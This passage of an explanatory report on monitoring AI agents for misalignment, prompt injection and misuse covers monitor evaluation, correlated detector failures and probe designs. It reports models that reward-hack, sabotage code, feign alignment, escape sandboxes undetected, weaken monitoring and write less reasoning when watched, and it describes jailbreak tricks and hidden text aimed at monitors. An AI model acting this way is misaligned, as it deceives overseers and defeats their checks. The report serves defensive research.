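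Misbehaviour can also grow out of ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and pretend to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do either. This is closer to how a company might produce a misaligned model by accident.

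It is still not a natural sample, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where they would work. A detector tested on this model might recognise its usual cheats but miss a model that had learned different ones. The label also applies to the model as a whole, and even a badly misaligned model may behave honestly in most of its sessions.

Training a model by reward doesn't show what it intended either. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications and received more reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think that a habit is more likely, but that nobody can tell without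 further investigation.

Some test data involves no misbehaving model. Apollo Research had a language model edit records of agents at work to insert failures of a chosen type and severity, such as passwords written into a source file. A filter removed implausible results and left 2,904 records across five types of failure. Because the researchers know what they inserted, the records are good examples for a monitor that judges actions, but they are poor examples for a probe that looks for intent, since no model decided to do what the edited records show. Apollo also told each monitor which type of failure to look for, which it wouldn't be told in real use.

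### How far the critique reaches

One of several workarounds that Smith and colleagues consider is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained to do this. Some researchers who build lie detectors find this approach more promising than Smith and colleagues do. They argue that researchers can measure whether a model believes many plain factual statements, for instance by checking that its answers stay the same across contexts. Smith and colleagues reply that role-play, reflexes and shifting beliefs cause similar problems when looking for falsehoods, though they agree that the approach is valuable.

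Another option is to label a session as deceptive when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but every deceptive example then contains an explicit statement of intent, and any session where the model deceives without stating its intent is labelled honest. A detector could score perfectly on this data by recognising talk of deception, and its score wouldn't show whether it can detect deception by models that don't write their plans down.

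Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on serious ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. They are hopeful about agents, whose actions may contradict what they report.

The critique is strongest against detectors of intent. A company can catch agents that falsely report passing tests by running the tests itself. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) relies partly on such checkable tasks, and aims to turn $10 million to $100 million of spending into extremely good monitors for coding agents. Such monitors could catch a great deal of misaligned behaviour without determining any model's intent. They wouldn't cover the hospital's mediocre tests, where the gaps counted as sabotage only because of the agent's aim.

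### Estimating what a monitor misses

Developers need to estimate how many cases they miss, and for misalignment they do this using made-up examples. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined how Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors that review their own agents' work after the fact. Both companies write records containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, called synthetic attacks, and count how many the monitor flags.

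GovAI found the published figures insufficient for an outsider to judge the whole system. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before a person reads it. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish how much of their agents' output the monitors cover, how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. Together, the first three give the share of attacks that the company would actually catch:

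share caught = share monitored × share sent to review × share escalated.

Suppose the monitors cover 99% of the agents' work and flag 90% of synthetic attacks, but later filters keep only 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they read. The share of monitored attacks sent to review is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the share of all attacks caught is 0.99 × 0.54 × 0.8, or about 43%. A company that published only the 90% would make its monitoring look about twice as effective as it is. If it had found six real cases, it could estimate that there were about 14 in total, including eight it had missed. If it had found none, the rule of three from the earlier calculation would put the upper limit on real cases at about seven.

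The estimate fails if real attacks are subtler than synthetic ones, so GovAI also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks as similar to real ones as possible. Nobody can check that similarity directly without real attacks for comparison.

A company can also estimate the total number of cases by comparing two independent searches, as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting the tags in a second catch. If a monitor finds a cases, employees find b, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is ab/m. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. If the monitor found 50 cases and employees found ten of the same ones, the estimate would be 50 × 10/10 = 50, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and GovAI points out that the overlap means little if employees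 notice only obvious cases. The estimate would still be 50 if there were another 200 cases hidden too well for either search to find.

Outside evaluators could make these estimates more trustworthy. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every internal use of the agents and that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which agents run inside the company without its control. These two claims correspond roughly to the coverage and detection terms in the formula. Evaluators could write synthetic attacks that the monitor's designers had never seen, so the designers could not tune the monitor to the test.

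Apollo Research announced a pilot at OpenAI in November 2026. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months there investigating, among other things, whether models subvert oversight during internal use and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, recommends going further, with continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators with this access can find out which sessions went unmonitored and what the filters discarded, but they will still need invented attacks to measure how much the monitor misses.

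### What a unified detector would learn

A detector trained on all three threats will learn most from the threat with the most labelled examples. Suppose a company collects 100,000 examples of misuse, 20,000 of injection and 500 of misalignment. Misalignment then makes up about 0.4% of the harmful data. If every example counts equally in training, an adjustment that catches another 1% of the misuse examples gains 1,000 correct answers, twice as many as catching every misalignment example would.

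The company could balance the totals by counting each misaligned example 200 times. But the 500 examples might come from four or five model organisms, and the extra weight would strongly push the detector towards learning whatever those organisms happen to share. It would add no information about other kinds of misalignment. The company may end up with a good detector of injection and misuse, but the only evidence that it catches misalignment would come from a handful of artificial models.

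Supporters of anomaly detection can answer that a detector learns from normal sessions, which are plentiful, so a shortage of misaligned examples shouldn't bias its training. Normal data can also be used to set the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold for their injection probe so that it flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications it was trained on.

With that threshold, the probe caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones. Kale and Vishwanath could measure these rates because they had thousands of attacks to test the probe on. With only normal traffic, they could have estimated how many false alarms to expect, but not how many attacks the probe would catch. They also couldn't have judged whether 1% was a sensible choice, because accepting twice as many false alarms is worthwhile only if the probe then catches enough additional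 attacks.

A developer with an anomaly detector for misalignment has the same problem, but doesn't have thousands of labelled examples as there are for attacks. Two detectors could each flag 1% of normal sessions even if one catches most misaligned sessions and the other catches none. The developer couldn't tell from the normal data which detector was better.

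## Failures that one detector would share across threats

A developer who can't measure what a detector misses can add a second one and hope it catches what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same sessions. A correlated blind spot is a single weakness that makes several detectors miss the same case, or makes one detector miss several threats.

### What a second detector is worth

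Suppose two detectors each miss a share m of harmful sessions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same session m² of the time. If they tend to miss the same sessions, the phi coefficient φ measures that tendency. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, and it equals 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The share of harmful sessions that both detectors miss is

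m² + φm(1 − m).

The table applies the formula to two detectors that each miss 10%.

| φ | Both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint misses, and correlation matters more as detectors improve. If each detector misses only 1% of harmful sessions, both will miss the same session 1 time in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about 50 times in 10,000 at φ = 0.5.

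A correlated blind spot also makes the fish-tagging estimate of how many cases a company has missed too low. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions and φ is 0.5. Each detector finds 90, and both find the same 85.5 on average, so the estimated total is 90 × 90/85.5, or 94.7. Together the detectors find 94.5, so the company would conclude that it had missed almost none, when it had actually missed five or six.

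If a single detector misses a threat, running it again on the same evidence normally gives the same answer. With three separate detectors, one can catch what another missed, but only where their coverage overlaps, for instance when a monitor of actions catches an injection that the scan of incoming text missed. If each covers only its own threat and is broken 2% of the time, every threat goes unwatched 2% of the time, the same as with a single detector that is broken 2% of the time. But when the single detector breaks, all three threats go unwatched at once. Three independent detectors would all be broken together only 0.0008% of the time, though at least one would be broken almost 6% of the time.

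### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption, that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The Airbus A310 had two such programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

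In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

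Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those too. If that pair had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Their φ was about 0.59.

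About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing removes individual slips but leaves common misconceptions. The second explanation is a concern for anyone who tunes several monitors on the same collection of attacks, because the misses that remain may be the ones the monitors share.

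*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions of the missile program, 23 each in Pascal, Rust and Python. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, compared the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. The Pascal programs had 426 joint failures where six were expected, the Rust programs had 424 where six were expected, and the Python programs had 424 where 57 were expected. The agents' programs seemed to fail less often than the students' programs had, but their failures still coincided.

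A second program can still help. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and Les Hatton later showed that several versions can still bring useful gains without independence. Likewise, at φ = 0.5 a second detector still cuts the misses from 10% to 5.5%, but it is dangerous to plan for the 1% that independence would give.

### Models that make the same mistakes

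Monitors today are often language models, and two large studies have compared the mistakes of such models. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%.

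Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. Using a different company's model therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

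The 60% isn't a value of φ. A monitor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, so two monitors that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, and what matters is how often they are wrong on the same session. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that is closer to this, called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

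Here c_obs is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If two detectors miss equally often, k computed on the harmful sessions equals the φ in the joint-miss formula.

Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer a model prefers and how confident it is. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The questions were exam-style and the models are now old, so the studies don't provide a value of φ for two current monitors watching an agent, but they do make it unsafe to assume that φ is zero.

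### Traffic that nobody logged

A session that never reaches the logs is invisible to every detector that reads them. If a share u of harmful sessions goes unlogged, and two detectors miss the rest independently, the share that both miss is

u + (1 − u)m².

If two detectors each independently miss 10% of logged harmful sessions, leaving 1% of harmful sessions unlogged doubles the share that both miss from 1% to 2%. A third such detector would lower that share to 1.1%, but no number of detectors could lower it below 1%.

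Unlogged sessions are unlikely to be a random sample of all sessions. At OpenAI they were mostly in custom or local set-ups, where an agent may have unusual access. An employee who knows which set-up isn't logged can choose it for misuse, and a detector that relies on logs can't catch anything done by an agent that always works there. A company could measure excellent recall on its logged traffic without learning anything about these sessions.

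*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that a monitoring system record what it could observe. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval before it uses a powerful tool, and the log contains no approval. If the recording system was working, Brömme classes the approval as "unobserved", which is grounds for an alarm but doesn't prove that nobody gave it. If the recording system had failed, or nobody can establish whether it was working, the approval is "unknown". A detector that receives only a list of events can't distinguish the two cases, so it may treat a recording failure as a period when nothing happened.

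Brömme also warns against counting sources as independent just because they are separate. Two logs that pass through the same server can fail together. UK AISI's Tor alert was valuable partly because it came from general security monitoring and didn't depend on any judgement about the agent's transcript.

### A monitor built from the model it watches

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent is typically used to monitor another. A developer has good reasons to use its own best model, which it understands, controls and can run at cost. But the monitor may then share the watched agent's weaknesses under all three threats. If a cover story leads the agent to treat a theft as a routine migration, the monitor may treat it the same way. If the agent mistakes planted text for a genuine instruction, the monitor may too. And if training gave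 the agent a bad disposition, a monitor built from the same model may also have it.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that use models as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to earn higher scores, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

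Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks down right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Similarly, a monitor weaker than the agent it watches could raise false alarms about good work beyond its own ability and pass mistakes it would have made itself.

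However, a monitor built from the same model as the agent would not necessarily share all of the agent's errors. In one case, a Mythos 5 agent didn't recognise that the systems were real, but copies of the model that saw its tool results without the surrounding context mostly did. The agent's error came largely from the context, so a monitor built from the same model could have avoided it by reading the tool results alone. Neither judging study tested a model monitoring a copy of itself at work, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

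### Readable reasoning

UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report on oversight. According to Taylor's (2026) summary of the report, *Loss of Oversight*, the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but it is under significant pressure. Watching only actions provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but isn't sufficient. Methods that read activations are promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

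*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures from the pre-release tests that UK AISI reported in December 2026. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing may not need to write down a harmful plan, though maths problems are an imperfect guide to how much planning it could hide.

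Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model code-named DERWENT succeeded undetected in 32% of its attempts. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes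 that needed the most complex series of actions.

These results undermine the natural fallback of relying on a model's actions if its reasoning stops being readable. Greater capability probably causes both trends, since a more capable model needs less written reasoning and can also find ways of acting that look harmless. Two sources of evidence that seem separate can therefore weaken together.

A model that knows about the monitor can also leave less evidence for it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind and OpenAI report that their newest models are harder to monitor than the previous ones.

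Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer at the same time. If models misbehaved less often and the monitor's miss rate stayed the same, fewer incidents would go undetected. But if misbehaviour halved while the miss rate tripled, undetected incidents would still rise by 50%. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

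Losing readable reasoning would hurt the detection of misalignment most, because misalignment leaves no trace in the incoming text. A unified detector's overall recall would hardly reflect the loss. The same trend could also weaken the detection of injection and misuse. Taylor notes that current systems store memories and exchange messages as text, and that future ones might use formats people can't easily interpret. A scanner built for text could not read an instruction planted in such a memory.

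### When one threat helps another

A single incident can involve two threats. Suppose an insurer's agent reads a letter uploaded by a claimant, and the letter contains hidden text aimed at whatever system reviews the session. The monitor reads the letter as part of the record. If the text misleads the monitor into approving the session, the monitor also approves everything else that happened there, such as the agent altering the claim file to hide its own mistake. The claimant's attack can therefore hide the agent's misconduct, even if the claimant didn't intend that.

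If there is only one detector, a single successful attack of this kind removes protection against all three threats for that session. Misses are also likely to cluster, because the monitor reads hostile text in the same sessions as the agent. High recall on sessions without such text would be a poor guide to how many attacks the detector misses in the sessions that contain it.

Brömme's defensive principle is to treat everything from the monitored agent as untrusted evidence, even when the agent was allowed to produce it. An agent with permission to write a report can follow every step of the procedure and still write one that misleads the monitor. A one-way channel from the agent to the monitor prevents the agent from changing the monitor's settings, but it doesn't stop misleading reports, because they arrive through the permitted channel.

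Brömme therefore separates reading from deciding. Simple, hardened software first records what happened. A language model can then interpret the text in isolation, but it can't change the rules, the stored evidence or past findings, or take action against anyone. Its output counts only as a claim. In the insurer's case, the model might report that a manager appears to have approved the payment, but that wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires a record from the approval system itself.

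Brömme acknowledges that the principle has limits. Isolation restricts what a misled analyser can do, but the analyser's claim may still influence the outcome wherever the rules give it weight. Brömme adds that a classifier that reads the agent's own material shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what the agent did. The proposal includes no experiments, so its effect on recall and false alarms is unknown. Auto mode applies a stricter version of the principle. Its action classifier never receives tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so it has less information about the session.

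A model can also produce the text that misleads another system. In UK AISI's July incident, an agent left instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers unintended communication between agents, including engagement with messages from outside agents. An injection scanner that checks web pages but not files written by the company's own agents would miss instructions left in those files. A misalignment monitor might also miss them if it examines only the later agent, which was just following what it read.

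OpenAI also reported in 2026 that its agents had tried to weaken the monitoring of its internal work, but according to 凤凰网, the agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases.

### What a single view can connect

Incidents that cross categories are also the best argument against splitting the work completely. Suppose the insurer has one team for injections and another for misalignment. The first team finds suspicious text in a letter, sees nothing unusual in the agent's next few steps, and closes the case. An hour later, the agent skips a required approval and makes a payment. The second team sees an agent that broke a rule for no apparent reason. The letter is part of the explanation for the payment, but neither team has a reason to ask the other what it saw.

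Combining the two signs can greatly improve precision. Suppose suspicious text appears in 1% of harmless sessions and a skipped approval in another 1%, independently of each other. In sessions with a successful injection, each sign appears 70% of the time and both appear 50% of the time. If one session in 10,000 contains a successful injection, an alarm based on one sign alone is right about 0.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for an alarm that requires both. Recall falls from 70% to 50%, but a team can realistically investigate every alarm.

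The improvement depends on the two signs being unrelated in harmless sessions. If the insurer's security staff regularly test the agent with suspicious letters and also have permission to skip approvals, both signs will appear together in harmless sessions much more often, and precision will be much lower.

Timing alone doesn't establish a cause. To link a deviation to an outside source, Brömme requires an identifiable source, evidence that its content reached the agent, and a path to the deviation that fits the order of events. Similar wording in the source and the action isn't enough. Even when all these conditions hold, the finding shows only that the source and the deviation are associated.

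This caution helps analysts find misalignment. About 1% of misaligned sessions would also contain suspicious text by chance, if such text is as common in them as in harmless sessions. But misalignment is probably so rare that an analyst who sees both signs will nearly always be right to blame the injection, and may stop checking. A model that skipped the approval because it was misaligned would then be recorded as another victim of a malicious letter. AttriGuard, a 2026 system that Brömme cites, tests whether a tool call follows from the user's intent or from untrusted material the agent has read. If a harmful call follows from neither, the analyst has a reason to investigate the model.

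## Sharing sensors while keeping separate decisions

A security team that collects evidence about all three threats in one place still has to use it to make a decision about each session. Decision theory gives the best possible rule for a single detector, but applying that rule requires a lot of information.

### The best possible single detector

Suppose a detector can only flag a session or let it pass, and each session is either harmless or contains exactly one of three threats. Let π₀ be the share of sessions that are harmless and π_k the share that contain threat k. Let p₀(x) be the probability that a harmless session produces observations x, and p_k(x) the probability that a session containing threat k does. Let c_F be the loss from a false alarm and c_k the loss from missing threat k.

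If the detector flags the sessions that look like x, it pays for the harmless ones among them, which costs c_F π₀ p₀(x) on average. If it lets them pass, it pays for the harmful ones. It should therefore flag them when letting them pass would cost more:

Σ c_k π_k p_k(x) > c_F π₀ p₀(x).

Dividing both sides by the right-hand side gives

w₁L₁(x) + w₂L₂(x) + w₃L₃(x) > 1,

where L_k(x) = p_k(x)/p₀(x) and w_k = c_k π_k/(c_F π₀).

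The likelihood ratio L_k measures how many times more common sessions like x are under threat k than among harmless sessions. An ideal detector built only for threat k would use L_k as its score, and the ideal unified score is a weighted sum of these three specialised scores. To compute that sum, a designer needs the knowledge that a unified anomaly detector was supposed to make unnecessary: what injected, misused and misaligned sessions each look like, how common they are, and how much each kind of miss matters.

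The earlier example had a million sessions, with 1,000 cases of misuse, 100 injections and one case of misalignment. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for misuse, 500 times for injection and 100,000 times for misalignment, the weights are about 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. Misalignment therefore counts as much as misuse, even though it is 1,000 times rarer.

The real advantage of a combined score is that it adds up weak evidence. For example, a session with likelihood ratios of 5 for misuse, 4 for injection and 4 for misalignment is mildly suspicious in every way. Its score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the detector flags it. Three separate detectors with the same costs would need ratios above 10, 20 and 10, so none of them would flag it.

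An anomaly detector fits into the same formula. If a designer assumes that harmful sessions are spread evenly over all possible sessions, every p_k(x) is a constant, and the rule flags sessions with low p₀(x). Real threats aren't spread evenly, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the units, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument about density. But a designer could make this assumption for misalignment alone, where examples are scarcest, and use specialised scores for the other two threats. The anomaly score would then be one term in the sum. It could catch bizarre misaligned sessions but would miss those that look ordinary.

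The formula also assumes that every alarm leads to the same response. A developer who keeps only the total can't tell whether the misuse term or the misalignment term raised it, so they don't know whether to suspend an account or investigate the model.

### Four ways to build it

In practice, developers can combine detectors in four main ways.

| Design | What the threats share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
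| One score | Everything, including the threshold | An alarm doesn't identify the threat |
| Shared features with a separate output for each threat | The sensors and the features computed from them | A flaw in the features affects every output |
| Specialised detectors, with an alarm if any of them fires | Only the final alarm | False alarms add up |
| A cheap screen followed by costly review | The screen, the reviewers or both | Reviewers never see what the screen misses |

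The second design saves most of the money that a single score would save. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. One probe therefore uses about 0.005% as much computation as the small model, and three use about 0.014%. Once a company has the activations, merging three outputs into one saves almost no computation. The main expenses are the training examples for each probe and the reviewers who follow up its alarms.

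The third design comes close to the ideal rule. If each specialised detector fires when its term of the weighted sum exceeds 1, the detectors flag only sessions that the ideal detector would also flag, because the sum then exceeds 1 too. They miss sessions like the mildly suspicious one. If each detector instead fires when its term exceeds one third, they catch everything the ideal detector would, because three terms can't add up to more than 1 unless at least one is above a third. The lower threshold also causes some extra false alarms.

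The fourth design can be combined with any of the others. For example, one screen could pass sessions to three specialised reviewers, or three probes could pass sessions to one reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode also has two stages, but both check an action for the same thing.

### Dividing the false alarms

Suppose a company runs three detectors and can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless sessions. The share of harmless sessions that at least one detector flags can't exceed the sum of the three separate false alarm rates, so the company stays within its limit if each detector has a rate of 0.033%. If the detectors often flag the same harmless sessions, each can have a higher rate, up to 0.1% if they always flag the same ones.

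A smaller false-alarm budget lowers recall. In a simple example, a session has three independent features, each normally distributed across harmless sessions, and each threat raises a different feature by four standard deviations. A detector for one threat, with the whole budget, would set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean and catch that threat 82% of the time. With a third of the budget, the threshold rises to 3.40 and recall falls to 72%.

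A single Mahalanobis score over the three features would catch only about 59% of each threat with the same total number of false alarms, because some of those alarms would come from sessions with unusually low values or odd combinations that none of the threats produces. The ideal weighted sum would do barely better than the three separate detectors here, because two features are rarely high at the same time.

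The company can divide its false-alarm budget unequally. A false misuse alarm might lead to an honest user being refused, while a false misalignment alarm might take up half an hour of an analyst's time. The company could allow rates of 0.01% for misuse, 0.02% for injection and 0.07% for misalignment. In a million harmless sessions, that would mean at most 100 wrongful refusals, 200 needless warnings about web pages and 700 sessions for analysts to read. A single score would also produce 1,000 false alarms, but the company couldn't ensure that most of them led only to an analyst's review.

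### Anthropic's filter for weapons

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described a system that uses a low-compute probe to select traffic for a more compute-intensive check. Both systems target only misuse.

Anthropic's system covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and attackers exploited that separation. Some scattered a forbidden question across several program functions, then asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that its answer looked harmless without the request, which the output classifier didn't receive.

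Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made attacks harder, but the system cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and later replaced the smaller one with a linear probe on the model's own activations.

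The table compares the four versions. Paid testers tried to find a single attack that worked on eight questions about weapons. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
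|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because the last three rates are based on only two, five and one serious weaknesses. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

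Training the probe required a trick. The probe has to give a score as each token appears, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several innocent paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z_t at each position t, then weighted that position's error by

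exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Positions that the probe considers harmless receive almost no weight, so it can give innocent paragraphs a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange receives a lot of weight, as it should, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe would be unusable if it refused 5.5% of requests itself, but as a screen it only has to avoid missing attacks.

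For the escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier agree less than two classifiers do, so their misses are less correlated. A unified detector has a harder task than this system because it must make one decision about three threats, while the two sensors here contribute to a decision about only one.

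### Google's filter for hacking

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to recognise because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes the user's prompt and don't check its answers.

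Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A common design scores every token and averages the scores. A ten-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code hardly affects that average, because it makes up about 0.001% of the text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result. It could therefore handle long prompts after training only on short ones, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training costs.

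The table compares this probe with the simple one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. In the disguised attacks, another model had rewritten a harmful request as part of a story.

| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 6.18% |
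| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 2.04% |

The selected probe came close to Flash on the overall measure at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system can use the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and send the remaining prompts to Flash. When Flash handled 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

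The probe has a weighted error of 2.64% even though it misses 42% of disguised attacks, because a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a miss. Kramár and colleagues use this weighting because they want the probe almost never to bother ordinary users, and the threshold reflects the same priority.

Those weights would be a poor choice for misalignment, where a false alarm may waste only an analyst's time. Even if the same probe responded to both threats, the developer would want a different threshold for each.

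A misuse detector probably wouldn't catch both attacks on an AI system and the system's own misalignment. A probe for harmful prompts would have nothing to detect if an agent started to misbehave after an innocent prompt, and a filter for weapons isn't designed to flag a web page that tells an agent to forward somebody's inbox. But misuse probes and Goodfire's reward-hacking probes both use activations, so a developer could collect the activations once and run both kinds of probe side by side, each with its own threshold.

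### OpenAI's layers

The system OpenAI described in October 2026 takes the same resource-saving approach to monitoring the company's internal use of its models for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents. It is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. Its first three layers are the activation probes, the model-based reviewer and the investigative agent. A fourth layer carries out an automated investigation, and people respond to its findings.

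Using several layers keeps the cost of monitoring down. Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions. The probes cost almost nothing to run and pass 2% of the sessions, or 200,000, to a reviewer. The reviewer costs one cent per session and passes 1% of those, or 2,000, to an investigating agent. That agent costs one dollar per session and passes 100 to people. The reviewer and the investigating agent cost $2,000 each, whereas running the investigating agent on every session would cost $10 million.

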